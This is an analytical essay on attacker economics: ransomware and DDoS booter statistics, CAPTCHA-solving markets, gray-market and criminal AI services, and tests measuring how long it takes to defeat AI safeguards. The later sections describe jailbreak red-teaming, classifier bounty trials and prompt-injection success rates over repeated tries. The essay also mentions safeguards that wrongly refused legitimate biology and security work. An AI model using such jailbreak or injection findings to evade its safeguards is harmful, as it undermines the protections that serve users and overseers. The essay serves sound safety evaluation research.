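Total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025, but this fall may disappear because Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

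This looks like partial volume compensation, with the extra attacks making up for about 40% of the lost payers. Gangs' income held up mainly because the average payment rose by about 36%. Corsin Camichel, founder of eCrime.ch, which counted the claimed victims, said the figures suggest that "attackers are working harder for diminishing returns." Suppose gangs claimed 1,000 victims in 2024, and 638 of them paid. In 2025 they would have claimed 1,500, and 432 would have paid. If they had claimed only 1,000 again, 288 would have paid. To make up for all the lost payers, gangs would have needed 122% more victims instead of 50% more.

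The median payment rose much more than the average, perhaps because many victims who would have paid small ransoms paid nothing. The Record attributes the higher median to gangs pursuing larger victims. Camichel, however, saw gangs shift toward small and medium-sized companies on the assumption that such companies pay faster.

### Counting victims

The calculation with 1,000 victims assumes the gangs' claims are true. Gangs publish their victims' names on leak sites, and eCrime.ch counts the names. Arete, a company that helps organizations respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims' names or copied names from other gangs' sites.

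False claims would make attacks look more common and could also make payment look rarer. Chainalysis links the low payment rate to the surge in claimed victims, so it probably divides the number of payments by a total that includes those claims. If so, every false claim lowers the rate. But false claims can't easily explain the whole drop. Even if all 500 extra claims in the example were false, 432 of the 1,000 real victims would have paid, or 43%, which is still well below 64%.

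Refusals could also increase the number of claims directly, because gangs use leak sites to pressure victims who haven't paid. If gangs attacked 1,000 organizations every year and listed only those that refused to pay, a fall in the share who pay from 63.8% to 28.8% would increase the list from 362 names to 712. Claimed attacks would nearly double even though the number of actual attacks stayed the same. The real lists include some victims who paid, but this effect could still account for much of the 50% increase.

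Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortion, has better evidence that victims are paying less often. It counts its own clients, so false claims don't affect its figures. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* reports that the share of clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Among those whose attackers had only stolen data, 15% paid. Coveware thinks victims have learned that paying may not achieve anything. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete.

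Coveware's clients are not typical victims, since small victims are less likely to hire a negotiator. Their median payment that quarter halved from the previous quarter to $150,000, while a few very large payments raised the average 176% to $1.88 million. Victims of data theft have less reason to pay than victims whose files are locked. If gangs switch from locking files to stealing data, the overall payment rate can fall even if victims respond to each kind of attack as before.

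### Other reasons for more ransomware

Attacks may also have increased because it became easier to get into a victim's network. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell access to gangs. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company, told Chainalysis that the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. SANS, a security training organization, reported an average of about $671 for 2025.

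The price of access fell by two thirds, so supply must have grown faster than demand. If gangs seeking more victims to make up for refusals had been the only change, the price should have risen. Offers of access were between 48% and 278% higher in each of the first seven months of 2025 than a year earlier. Darkweb IQ attributes the growth in supply to automation, AI tools and large numbers of stolen passwords.

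However, the lower price of access by itself can't have made much difference to gangs' profits. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in. Cheaper access would matter more if gangs had previously been unable to find enough networks to attack. The number of claimed victims also didn't closely follow the number of access offers. Offers fell from 1,127 in June to 641 in December, while claimed victims reached a record in the last quarter.

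Police broke up several large gangs, and smaller ones took their place. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. More groups means more leak sites, and new groups have a reason to exaggerate their successes. But the number of groups fell back to 71 in the first quarter of 2026, and the ten largest increased their share of victims from 57% to 71%. Splintering was probably not the main cause of the high attack counts, because they didn't fall when the number of groups did.

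Check Point counted 2,122 ransomware victims in that quarter, 7.1% fewer than a year earlier. The earlier quarter included about 390 victims of one gang, Cl0p, which had attacked many companies at once through a single piece of software. With Cl0p's victims excluded from both quarters, the count rose by 5.3%. The count also grew compared with early 2024, both because there were 39% more groups and because the average group claimed 56% more victims.

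Refusals did not drive The Gentlemen, one of the fastest-growing groups, to attack more. It went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. Its founder had left another gang after a dispute over a commission of about $48,000, and the group had a stockpile of about 14,700 hacked devices. LockBit is an example of displacement. Before the 2024 takedown, more than half of its victims were in the United States. By early 2026 it was the fourth-largest group again, but only 21% of its claimed victims were American. Check Point suspects that it was avoiding countries whose police pursue gangs aggressively.

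The security company NCC Group counted 1,073 ransomware victims in August 2026, up from 973 in July and a new high for the year (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). NCC Group attributes the increase to advances in AI and to geopolitical tension.

Part of the growth in attacks since 2024 may still come from gangs making up for victims who refuse to pay, but the figures fit several other explanations at least as well. The harm is clearer, and it depends little on ransoms. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production lines in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), about three times what all ransomware gangs together received that year.

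### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for about $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

Police regularly seize booters' web addresses. On December 14, 2022, they seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had been among the first 48. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied what happened after the seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Some of these researchers had helped the police choose targets, so they had no obvious reason to play down the seizures' effects.

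Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second round came back. The typical time between registering a new address and getting the site running fell from eight hours after the first round to two after the second.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks using two networks of decoy servers (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the totals that booters publish on their own sites. They fitted a regression model to each weekly series to allow for trends and seasons. The model gives each effect as a change in the logarithm of the count. For example, the estimate of −0.499 for Hopscotch means that attacks fell to e^−0.499, or 61%, of the expected number. The table converts all the estimates in this way and compares the first round of seizures with the previous Christmas, when there was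 no takedown. UDP and TCP are two internet protocols, and booters are mostly associated with UDP attacks.

| Source | Weekly attacks before seizures | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect of seizures | Estimated effect of Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% | +24% |
| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
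| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | −1% | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% | −9% |

The first round had a statistically significant effect in every row except TCP attacks. Vu and colleagues conclude that it cut the worldwide number of attacks by 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks. The second round had no significant effect in any of the data.

The last column shows that in the Hopscotch and Netscout data, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did after the seizures. The data cover only these two Christmases, so the model's estimate of an ordinary Christmas dip rests on little evidence. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the seizures alone may have reduced attacks by less than the estimates suggest. They still think the seizures had an effect, partly because all four sources showed a significant drop in 2022, compared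 with only two in 2021.

### Where the customers went

The researchers ran the page that showed a police notice at seized web addresses, so they could follow visitors from one closed booter to the next. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses they recorded appeared at more than one seized site. British police had also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. These attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week.

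The operation was very successful as measured by web traffic, because booters that returned under new addresses lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, and the loss lasted. But the number of attacks recovered within weeks, so customers must have found other ways to attack, or new customers must have replaced them. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had escaped both rounds of takedowns. They grew no faster than before, and most of the recovery came from small new booters. After a similar takedown in 2018, the largest surviving booter had taken over much of the market.

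For about six weeks in the spring of 2023, a single account sent a seized booter around 500 requests a day for three-hour attacks on the same few targets. Vu and colleagues think the account belonged to a reseller whose software repeated failed requests, and that nobody noticed the booter was gone. Every request failed, but the number of requests rose, so counting them would have made the seizure look counterproductive.

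After the first round, 23 of the 48 booters never came back, and two of their operators openly looked for other work or tried to sell their code. Other booters have lasted for years. In September 2026, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which by one estimate had more than 550,000 users, after seizing another of its addresses in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

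Takedowns make attacks harder to buy but do not make each attack less likely to work, so they do not directly test volume compensation. They are a better test of displacement and replacement, both of which seem to have happened here.

### What time series can establish

A time series gives the best evidence of cause when something changes suddenly. Spam fell by 70% when McColo went offline, and no gradual trend could have caused that. But filters improved over a decade in which the number of email users, broadband connections and hijacked computers also grew. Any of these would correlate with the growth of spam about as well as filters do, and more years of data would not separate their effects.

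A comparison group can help show whether a defense leads to more attacks if attackers treat that group differently from the defended one. If an email provider tests a new filter on a random half of its accounts and spammers can't tell which ones have it, they will send the same amount to both halves. The experiment would show how much spam the filter stops, but not whether it leads spammers to send more. To measure that, the provider would have to compare groups that spammers can tell apart, such as whole countries or email services, and check whether spam had moved from one group to the other.

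British police happened to create such a comparison when they bought search advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The advertisements discouraged attackers rather than blocking attacks, but introducing a new filter in one country at a time would allow the same comparison for volume compensation.

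## Prices in the markets for getting past defenses

Attack counts rarely show why attackers tried more or less often. Prices can help explain this, because many attackers pay someone else to get them past a defense. If a website makes people solve a puzzle before they open an account, and a solution costs a tenth of a cent, the puzzle adds at most a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account. In the earlier models, an attacker who buys solutions pays a higher cost per attempt, c, to restore most of his success rate, s. When the price of a solution falls, the same puzzle gives less protection.

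The market price is an upper limit on the cost of getting past a defense, because some attackers know a cheaper way. The price can also mislead when demand falls. If the website gets better at closing fake accounts, for example, fewer people will want solutions, and their price may fall even though the website is safer than before.

### Buying and selling CAPTCHA solutions

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to distinguish people from bots, traditionally a row of distorted letters. Software had trouble reading the letters, so companies began paying people to solve CAPTCHAs for spammers. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this business by acting as both customers and workers.

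The researchers collected CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, a service that many other sites used. As customers of eight solving services, they sent each service one puzzle every five minutes for up to five months. They counted the most common answer as correct, and estimated from a check by hand that this was wrong about 8% of the time. They never used the solutions to open accounts.

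| Price per 1,000 solutions | Wrong answers | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 seconds |
| $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 seconds |
| $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 seconds |
| $5.00 | 13.4% | 15.9 seconds |
| $6.00 | 10.3% | 17.3 seconds |
| $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 seconds |
| $6.60 | 11.9% | 21.3 seconds |
| $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 seconds |

The $20 service was barely faster or more accurate than the first $1 service, although the researchers had offered the $1 service up to $2 for priority at busy times. Some of the expensive services got their customers through deals with the makers of spamming software. The $5 and $6.60 services closed during the study, probably because others were cheaper. The researchers also tested capacity by sending bursts of puzzles. The largest service solved up to 41 per second without reaching its limit, so it must have had at least 400 to 500 people at work.

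Motoyama and colleagues also signed up as workers on the two job sites that supplied the first $1 service and the $2 service. They sent each puzzle they received back to the same service as paying customers, to avoid solving puzzles for attackers themselves. The job sites paid workers between $0.50 and $1 per thousand puzzles. On one site, the 100 highest earners averaged $106 a month in early December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. This was similar to what low-paid textile workers in Asia earned.

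Pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010. Employers had moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The price of getting past CAPTCHAs therefore fell because of cheaper labor rather than easier puzzles.

A new kind of puzzle could push the price back up. In December 2009, one of Microsoft's sites began using a CAPTCHA that asked people to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Within six weeks, the $2 service offered to solve these for $4 per thousand. It got 46.5% of them right and took more than twice as long as usual.

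### A charge that stops only low-value abuse

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA works as a small charge for each use. It stops abuse worth less than the charge and slightly reduces the profit from other abuse.

If CAPTCHA solutions cost $1 per thousand, or $0.001 per account, a spammer who makes $0.0005 per account would lose money and stop. A spammer who makes $0.05 per account would keep $0.049, losing only 2% of his income. The price would have to rise to $50 per thousand to stop him. A price of $10 per thousand would stop a spammer who makes $0.005 per account, but a price of $1 would not. Like Eaton and colleagues' charge per message, the cost of a CAPTCHA gives nobody a reason to make more attempts.

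A CAPTCHA that is cheap to solve can still be useful alongside other defenses. Motoyama and colleagues cited an estimate that each spam message earned about $0.00001. If solving a CAPTCHA costs $0.001, a spammer has to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover that cost, and loses money if the email provider closes the account sooner. The provider can therefore save more intrusive checks for accounts that approach 100 messages.

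Google was already doing something similar, asking for confirmation by text message when several people seemed to be signing up from the same internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand, but after this change they became hard to buy at any price. Motoyama and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but if it is right, the phone check added far more to the cost of an account than the CAPTCHA did.

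The owner of one solving service told the researchers that five to ten of his thousands of customers sent 75% of the puzzles. The researchers took this as a sign that the charge had left mainly the most efficient spammers in business. This is weak evidence, because many ordinary businesses also depend on a few large customers.

### Software solvers and newer puzzles

Programs that solve CAPTCHAs cost almost nothing to run, but in 2010 they could seldom compete with people. The owner of the solving service had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time." One program solved 18% of recent reCaptcha puzzles, compared with 75% to 90% for human workers. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to develop would need 20 million correct answers to become cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per thousand. Websites tended to notice the program and make it useless by changing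 the puzzle well before that.

With CAPTCHAs, the website has the advantage because it produces new variants and attackers have to adapt. In most arms races over spam or malware, these roles are reversed. AI weakens the website's advantage if one model can read many kinds of puzzles. If adapting a solver to a new puzzle costs $100 instead of $10,000, the solver pays for itself after 200,000 correct answers instead of 20 million, so changing the puzzle every few months no longer protects the website.

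Machine learning defeated CAPTCHAs based on distorted letters. By 2023, fewer than 12% of the top websites with CAPTCHAs still used distorted letters. Most had switched to CAPTCHAs that also track a visitor's behavior, such as mouse movements, and sometimes show no puzzle.

People also solve these newer CAPTCHAs for money. For *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues ran simulated workers on two solving services in 2023 and recorded which websites' CAPTCHAs customers wanted solved. They made the workers fail every attempt so that the study never helped an attacker. Over 92 days, they recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% were for Twitter, mostly to open bot accounts. Other customers were trying to buy tickets to a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, book visa appointments or file false claims in lawsuits.

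The services charged about $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, roughly what the cheap ones had charged in 2010. Websites had replaced most of their CAPTCHAs since then, but the new ones were not much more expensive to get past. An extra cost of less than half a cent per CAPTCHA makes no difference to someone who resells concert tickets. AI had probably not yet replaced the human workers, since a program that reliably solved the newer CAPTCHAs at almost no cost should have pushed the price well below what those workers need to earn.

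At those prices, all 425,257 requests would have cost the customers between $425 and $1,700. These requests came through only four worker accounts, so the services must have handled many more. When Motoyama and colleagues posed as workers, they recorded about 54,000 puzzles in 82 days and identified most of the websites the puzzles came from. The larger figure doesn't show that attacks had increased, because the two studies used different services and each total depends on how many worker accounts the researchers ran and how quickly those accounts took on puzzles.

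### Accounts, identities and resold AI access

Checks that require a real person cost much more to get past. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined about 300 tasks on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Eight involved account or credential fraud and offered a median of $13 per person. Four involved using someone else's identity and offered a median of $60 an hour. Tasks that involved manipulating social media paid a median of only $1, and one of these tasks was open to 500 people.

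An account that costs $13 is 13,000 times as expensive as a CAPTCHA solution at $1 per thousand. The spammer who makes $0.05 per account could not afford it, but someone who expects to make $100 from an account before the provider closes it could. These medians come from a handful of offers, and perhaps no one accepted them.

Resold access to AI models can cost less than the official price. AI companies don't sell to some countries, including China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the growth of a shadow market to these restrictions and to official prices that many students and researchers can't afford. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes suppliers to this market, such as farms that open accounts in bulk, sellers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. Some resellers also exploit free trials or stolen credit cards, according to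 Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

According to *Dark Token Economy*, a report on this trade by the security company SOCRadar, resellers charge up to 90% less than the official price. The restrictions impose costs on resellers, but the price doesn't show how large those costs are, because AI companies and the owners of stolen cards cover much of the bill. Customers can therefore end up paying less than if there were no restrictions. SOCRadar also reports that resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model in nearly half of all calls and keep a record of every prompt.

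Many of the customers are developers who want ordinary access, so the size of this trade is a poor measure of the demand for harmful help. The trade does make bans less effective, because when a provider closes an account that a reseller shares among many customers, the reseller has to replace it and the customer who broke the rules may notice nothing.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers offer AI that will help with crimes. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious AI services, and one seller had posted 11 of them. Those 25 listings covered 14 services, which offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Most charged between $65 and $199 a month, but one charged $0.78 for 50 messages and another charged a one-time fee of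 $10.

The researchers worked out what kind of model nine of the services used and studied 198 free projects on two public platforms for sharing chatbots.

| Underlying model | Services for sale | Free projects |
|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards | 5 | 196 |
| Older OpenAI model without them | 3 | 0 |
| Open-weight model without them | 1 | 2 |

Five of the nine services (about 56%) and 99% of the free projects therefore depended on models with safeguards, usually through a jailbreak. Only one service (11%) and 1% of the projects used open-weight models that needed no evasion. The study's summary lists one of the five services as uncensored, but the study's tests identified it as a jailbroken GPT-3.5. Nine services are too few for a reliable percentage, and the platforms' choice of models affects the figure for free projects.

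The three services that used older OpenAI models stopped working when OpenAI withdrew those models in January 2024. No company can shut down a service this way if the service runs on an open-weight model that the seller has already downloaded.

The best-known service, WormGPT, received $28,325 in less than two months at the two cryptocurrency addresses that the researchers traced. The money arrived in 84 payments, so at most 84 customers paid through those addresses. Some of them may have received nothing. The researchers paid for ten services and never got access to three of them, including WormGPT. If that failure rate were typical, a buyer would spend an average of 43% more than the advertised price to get access to a service.

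Buyers also couldn't judge quality by price. The $10 service was better at writing malicious code and phishing emails than one that cost $120 a month. None of the services could produce a working attack on either of two software flaws. These results are for 2023 models, and far more capable models are available now.

### Models with no safeguards to get past

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" open-weight models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. These models lack the training or filters that would make them refuse harmful requests. About three quarters were compressed versions of other models, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

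The researchers then examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models, which together named 61 models. Twenty promoted applications, and the other 12 explained how to run a model on one's own computer as an alternative to paid services such as WormGPT. All 32 involved open-weight models because the researchers searched for the names of such models. The study therefore can't show whether criminals had moved away from jailbreaks since 2023.

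Free models make the price of a jailbreak harder to interpret. Suppose a criminal could make $500 a month with a free open-weight model and $600 with a jailbroken model from a leading company. He would pay at most $100 a month for the jailbreak, however hard the company's safeguards were to beat. If the free model improved until he could make $590 with it, he would pay at most $10, so the price could fall by 90% with no change in the safeguards. A company that sees jailbreaks getting cheaper therefore needs to check whether its safeguards have weakened or the free alternatives have improved.

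Most of the commercial use the researchers found was unrelated to hacking. Of the 52 websites they identified that ran on uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two of the seven directories they searched listed only sexual chatbots, which exaggerates the difference. One role-play site charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and about 29% of the 52 sites were free.

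Criminals also have alternatives that don't involve AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found that offenders who used AI mostly used ordinary commercial products, and that beginners got more out of ready-made attack scripts than out of AI coding tools. It also found signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. The paper came out in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the more capable models released since.

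*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a more recent study of the dark web forum Dread, also found little discussion of AI. In a collection of posts about fraud, AI terms appeared in 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments. The names of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT appeared 109 times. People also mention these products to advertise them or to warn others about scams, so not every mention comes from a user or a buyer.

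### Honest people who pay for a bypass

Some people who have done nothing wrong still have a reason to pay for a way past a defense. Programs called humanizers reword text so that AI-text detectors classify it as human writing. They appeal to students who had AI write their essays, but also to students who wrote their own and fear a false accusation.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and a student would pay $2,000 to avoid an accusation of cheating. The risk costs her an average of $20 per essay, so a humanizer that removes it is worth buying for $10. At a university where 9,000 students write their own essays and 1,000 have AI write them, honest students could easily be the majority of buyers. If the university switched to a stricter detector that wrongly flagged 2%, more honest students would buy the humanizer, and sales would rise even if no more students cheated.

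The same could happen with AI safeguards. If a model often refuses legitimate questions from security researchers, some of them will look for a jailbreak or an uncensored model. Sales of either would then partly reflect how often the safeguard wrongly refuses requests.

### Why a new market doesn't mean more attacks

Suppose 1,000 spammers each open 1,000 accounts a day on a website with no CAPTCHA, for a total of a million. The website adds a CAPTCHA, and solutions cost $1 per thousand. For 900 of the spammers, an account is worth less than $0.001, so they quit. The other 100 still open 1,000 accounts a day each, so together they buy 100,000 solutions a day. The CAPTCHA has created a market with sales of $100 a day, but attempts have fallen by 90%.

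Sales can also rise while attempts stay the same, if attackers who used to solve their own puzzles start paying someone else to solve them. Attempts can rise without any visible market if attackers develop their own methods or trade privately. Advertisements are even harder to interpret than sales, since a seller can post the same offer many times and never find a customer.

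## Tests that measure how much effort AI safeguards demand

Ways to defeat most AI safeguards have no reliable market price, so researchers measure the effort required directly. They have people or programs attack a model and record how often the attacks succeed or how long they take. Some testers are specialists at a company or government institute, and others are members of the public competing for a prize. Developers also train AI models to attack other models.

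A test of this kind estimates s, the chance that a try succeeds, or c, what a try costs the attacker. It can't estimate N, the number of real attacks, because the testers attack only when asked. Suppose a safeguard takes six hours to defeat. Someone who values his time at $50 an hour would spend about $300 worth of time to get past it, which would deter him if he expected to gain $100 but not if he expected to gain $10,000. The test doesn't measure how many people are in each group.

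### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. Its specialists look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as the model would give without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's, about 40 times as long.

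Part of that difference arises because the expert beat the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes. Seven hours is therefore the first attacker's effort, comparable to the cost of developing a bypass that many others then buy. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such a jailbreak.

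AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, finding one took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests are often much easier to find. Open-weight models are also quick to jailbreak. More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In one comparison, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defenses.

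In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

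Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak tried in the AI Security Leaderboard's tests. The two results are compatible because AISI had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack, and OpenAI could fix what AISI found before other people tested the model. A published time to defeat a safeguard applies only to the version, kind of request and level of access tested.

FAR.AI, which runs the leaderboard, estimates costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost under $300 to break. For the two models whose safeguards were not broken, the test gives only a minimum cost, because nobody knows how much more work breaking them would have taken.

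OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models are expected to score low. The tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the public version.

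People can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Without an agreed scale, two testers could spend the same number of hours on the same model and report opposite results.

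### Trials of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large paid trial of an early set of classifiers. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves. A language model graded the answers against a list of the information they should contain.

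The researchers estimated from usage logs that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and checked this against the hours that participants reported. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, no successes in 4,720 hours would suggest that finding one takes at least 1,600 hours on average. But participants averaged only 26 hours each, and many probably tried the same ideas. One person who worked for 1,600 hours could learn from earlier attempts.

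This early version also refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. A revised version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The two trials' results may differ because of the questions or the testers as well as the classifiers.

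Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later system in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system used a fortieth of the computing power of their baseline design and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or about two a minute, and found one serious weakness. Each attempt took very little work, but at $50 an hour the one success cost $85,000 in labor, compared with $300 for a six-hour jailbreak. Because there was only one success, the true average cost per success could easily be several times higher or lower.

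A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate among people who work on a sensitive subject. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because its safeguards were stopping too much legitimate work (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic presumably considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, though it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Organizations that need the blocked capabilities can apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

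### How prizes distort effort

Anthropic's first trial offered up to $15,000. A tester who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere should take part only if he expects to win within 300 hours. He would stay away whether he expected the safeguard to take 500 hours to beat or 5,000. A trial that relies on this prize therefore can't distinguish between a 500-hour safeguard and a 5,000-hour one, and both will appear unbeaten. A criminal who expects to make $1 million would be willing to spend up to 20,000 hours at the same hourly rate.

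Competition further weakens testers' incentive to work if only the first winner gets paid, since each tester then has a smaller chance of earning anything. Testers may also put in fewer hours as a safeguard improves, just as contest theory predicts that underdogs will make less effort. The drop in successes would then overstate the improvement. Trial reports should therefore include the hours worked as well as the number of successes.

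A prize for a universal jailbreak also directs effort toward universal jailbreaks. A real attacker may need the answer to only one question, but a method that gets only that answer would not win the prize. Someone who finds a very good jailbreak may keep it or sell it instead of claiming the prize.

Other features of these trials make testers more persistent than real attackers, since testers don't risk prison and some enjoy the challenge. Testers may also get more feedback. According to Clymer and colleagues, one Anthropic bounty program let participants submit answers for grading every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong answers. A criminal who gets a plausible but wrong answer from a model may not find out until the project fails.

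Clymer and colleagues suggest paying some testers a flat wage plus a bonus for the requests they get the model to answer. The wage keeps testers working when success looks unlikely, and the bonus gives them a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues also suggest replacing contractors who perform much worse than the rest. They would avoid testers who own shares in the developer, because a successful jailbreak could delay a product launch. Government testers have less reason to hold back. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

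### Success after repeated tries

Tests of prompt injection often measure attackers' effort in tries instead of hours. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, or about 590 attacks per person. Dziemian (2026) reported that no model was immune.

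In the single-attacker models, n independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table compares this prediction with measured rates for two Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. They are for a test in which the model operates a computer without additional safeguards.

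| Model | Tries | Measured success | Predicted if tries are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

Ten tries against Opus 4.5 have nearly as high a chance of success as ten independent tries would, but 100 tries have the same chance as only about 21 independent ones. For Opus 4.6, 200 tries are equivalent to only about eight independent tries. Additional safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding test, none of the 200 tries worked even without these safeguards.

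The most likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 always resists in 37% of the test scenarios and fails on 7.5% of tries in the rest. Attacks would then succeed 4.7% of the time within one try, 34% within ten and 63% within 100, which almost exactly matches the measured rates. Other combinations would fit too. For example, in the scenarios that are hardest to attack, the model might fail once in several thousand tries instead of never, which a test of 100 tries would rarely detect.

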